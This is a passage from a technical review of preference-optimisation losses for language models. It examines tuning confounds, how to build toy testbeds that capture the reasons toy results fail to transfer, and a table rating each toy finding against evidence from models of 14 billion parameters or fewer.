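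SimPO's poor results on the small models may have more to do with its settings than with model size. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, its margin (γ/β) is 5 in average log-probability, far above the 0.2 to 0.75 that Meng and colleagues' recommended settings give. A sweep over γ/β at each model size would distinguish between the two explanations.

The same study compared DPO with 19 other losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds for each. The 19 included a hinge loss, which was the closest of them to SLiC. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the test could detect only large differences, since even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Li also found that a software fault had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs in the original experiments, which is a good reason to check that results vary across seeds.

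Some published comparisons try more hyperparameter settings for some methods than for others. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists three settings for DPO, four for IPO, 12 for SimPO and 16 for SLiC. If every setting were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, the best of 16 would beat the best of three by about 1.6 points on average. No comparison yet gives SLiC, DPO, IPO and SimPO the same careful tuning.

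### Why toy results fail to transfer, and how to build the causes into a toy

Language-model datasets contain very few comparisons relative to the number of possible responses, whereas a three-outcome testbed with 30,000 pairs has thousands of comparisons per outcome. An experimenter can imitate the shortage by using 1,000 outcomes and drawing only 500 pairs. About 37% of the outcomes will then never appear, and another 37% will appear exactly once, with either a single win or a single loss. The outcomes also need features that a network can use to generalise, such as positions on a line. A computer can still calculate the exact optimum by summing over all 1,000 outcomes.

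A toy run with early stopping should use the same stopping rule as the language model run. Developers can't measure how far a language model's policy is from the correct result, so they stop after a fixed number of steps or when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest. A toy run can follow the same rule, with the same optimiser, and then continue to convergence. Comparing the policy at the stopping point with the policy at convergence separates the effect of stopping early from the effect of the loss.

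Shared parameters can reverse the effect of training on a preferred response. The example with No, Never and Yes is the simplest way to add shared parameters to a toy model, and the four-prompt network in *Rethinking DPO* is slightly larger. Adding prompts while keeping the network fixed is also a useful test, because this alone made preferred responses lose probability on the bandit that Tajwar and colleagues used.

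Sequence length matters because small changes in token probabilities compound. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about seven times as likely. The token that ends a response can also cause problems. When Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels on pairs that differed only in style, the model repeated itself endlessly unless they left this token out of the loss. A toy version could use strings of one to six letters from a four-letter alphabet, which the policy writes one letter at a time and finishes with an end marker. There are only 5,460 such strings, so exact calculation is still possible. The experimenter can then change the strings' lengths without changing their rewards.

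Fixed data can also stop matching the policy as training proceeds. One run can copy the mixture in Skew Length by drawing 95% of the outcomes from a distribution unlike the reference policy and 5% from the reference policy. A second run can replace the pairs at regular intervals with pairs from the current policy. Recording the KL divergence between the policy and the source of its data shows how stale the data have become.

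Judges make mistakes both when they label the training data and when they score the result. In the puzzle experiments, the model made 20 attempts at each unfamiliar puzzle. At least one was correct for 26.9% of the puzzles, but the reward model picked a correct one for only 12.7%. PPO later exploited such errors. With the learned reward, the model improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting accuracy, whereas it kept improving with the exact reward.

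Even an automatic score can mislead. Li found that an untrained three-billion-parameter model was credited with solving 62.9% of the problems when its answers were read leniently, but only 10.7% when they had to follow the expected format. This difference is far larger than most differences between losses.

A toy testbed should include both random and systematic errors, because they have different effects. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random reduces the apparent reward gap between A and C from 1.79 to 1.30, but leaves the outcomes in the right order. If the judge instead always adds 1 to C's reward, DPO's optimum at β = 1 changes from (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) to (0.35, 0.26, 0.39). C becomes the most common response, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't correct this. Scoring the policy with the true p* reveals the error, which the same judge would miss.

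### Toy findings and the evidence from language models

All the language models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the ratings below apply to models of that size.

| Toy finding | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples improve training | Length tasks and AlpacaFarm (Tajwar and colleagues) | No test with human judges | Fairly strong |
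| Fresh samples matter most when the best responses are rare | Length tasks (Tajwar and colleagues) | No full-scale comparison | Moderate |
| Pushing down rejected responses beats imitation | Length tasks, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback (Tajwar and colleagues) | DPO did not improve on its starting model when most rejected responses were correct (Yamamoto and Kawahara) | Moderate, and dependent on the labels |
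| IPO is less sensitive than DPO to the regularisation strength | Familiar puzzles (Zhang and colleagues) | The sweep used the same range for both, although their scales differ | Weak |
| IPO's finite target leads to a better policy | Leads on two small models with fixed settings (Li) | No consistent lead after tuning (Gorbatovski and colleagues); late decline with IPO too (Yamamoto and Kawahara) | Mostly negative |
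| DPO at β behaves like IPO at β/4 | Best settings in six experiments (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Coarse searches, and no direct test | Moderate |
| Stopping time can matter more than the loss | Late declines with four losses (Yamamoto and Kawahara); few corrected rankings at the lowest validation loss (*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*) | Few datasets | Moderate |
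| Preferred responses can lose probability | Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm (Tajwar and colleagues) | They gained probability with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback (Tajwar and colleagues) | Strong that it happens, weak on the cause |
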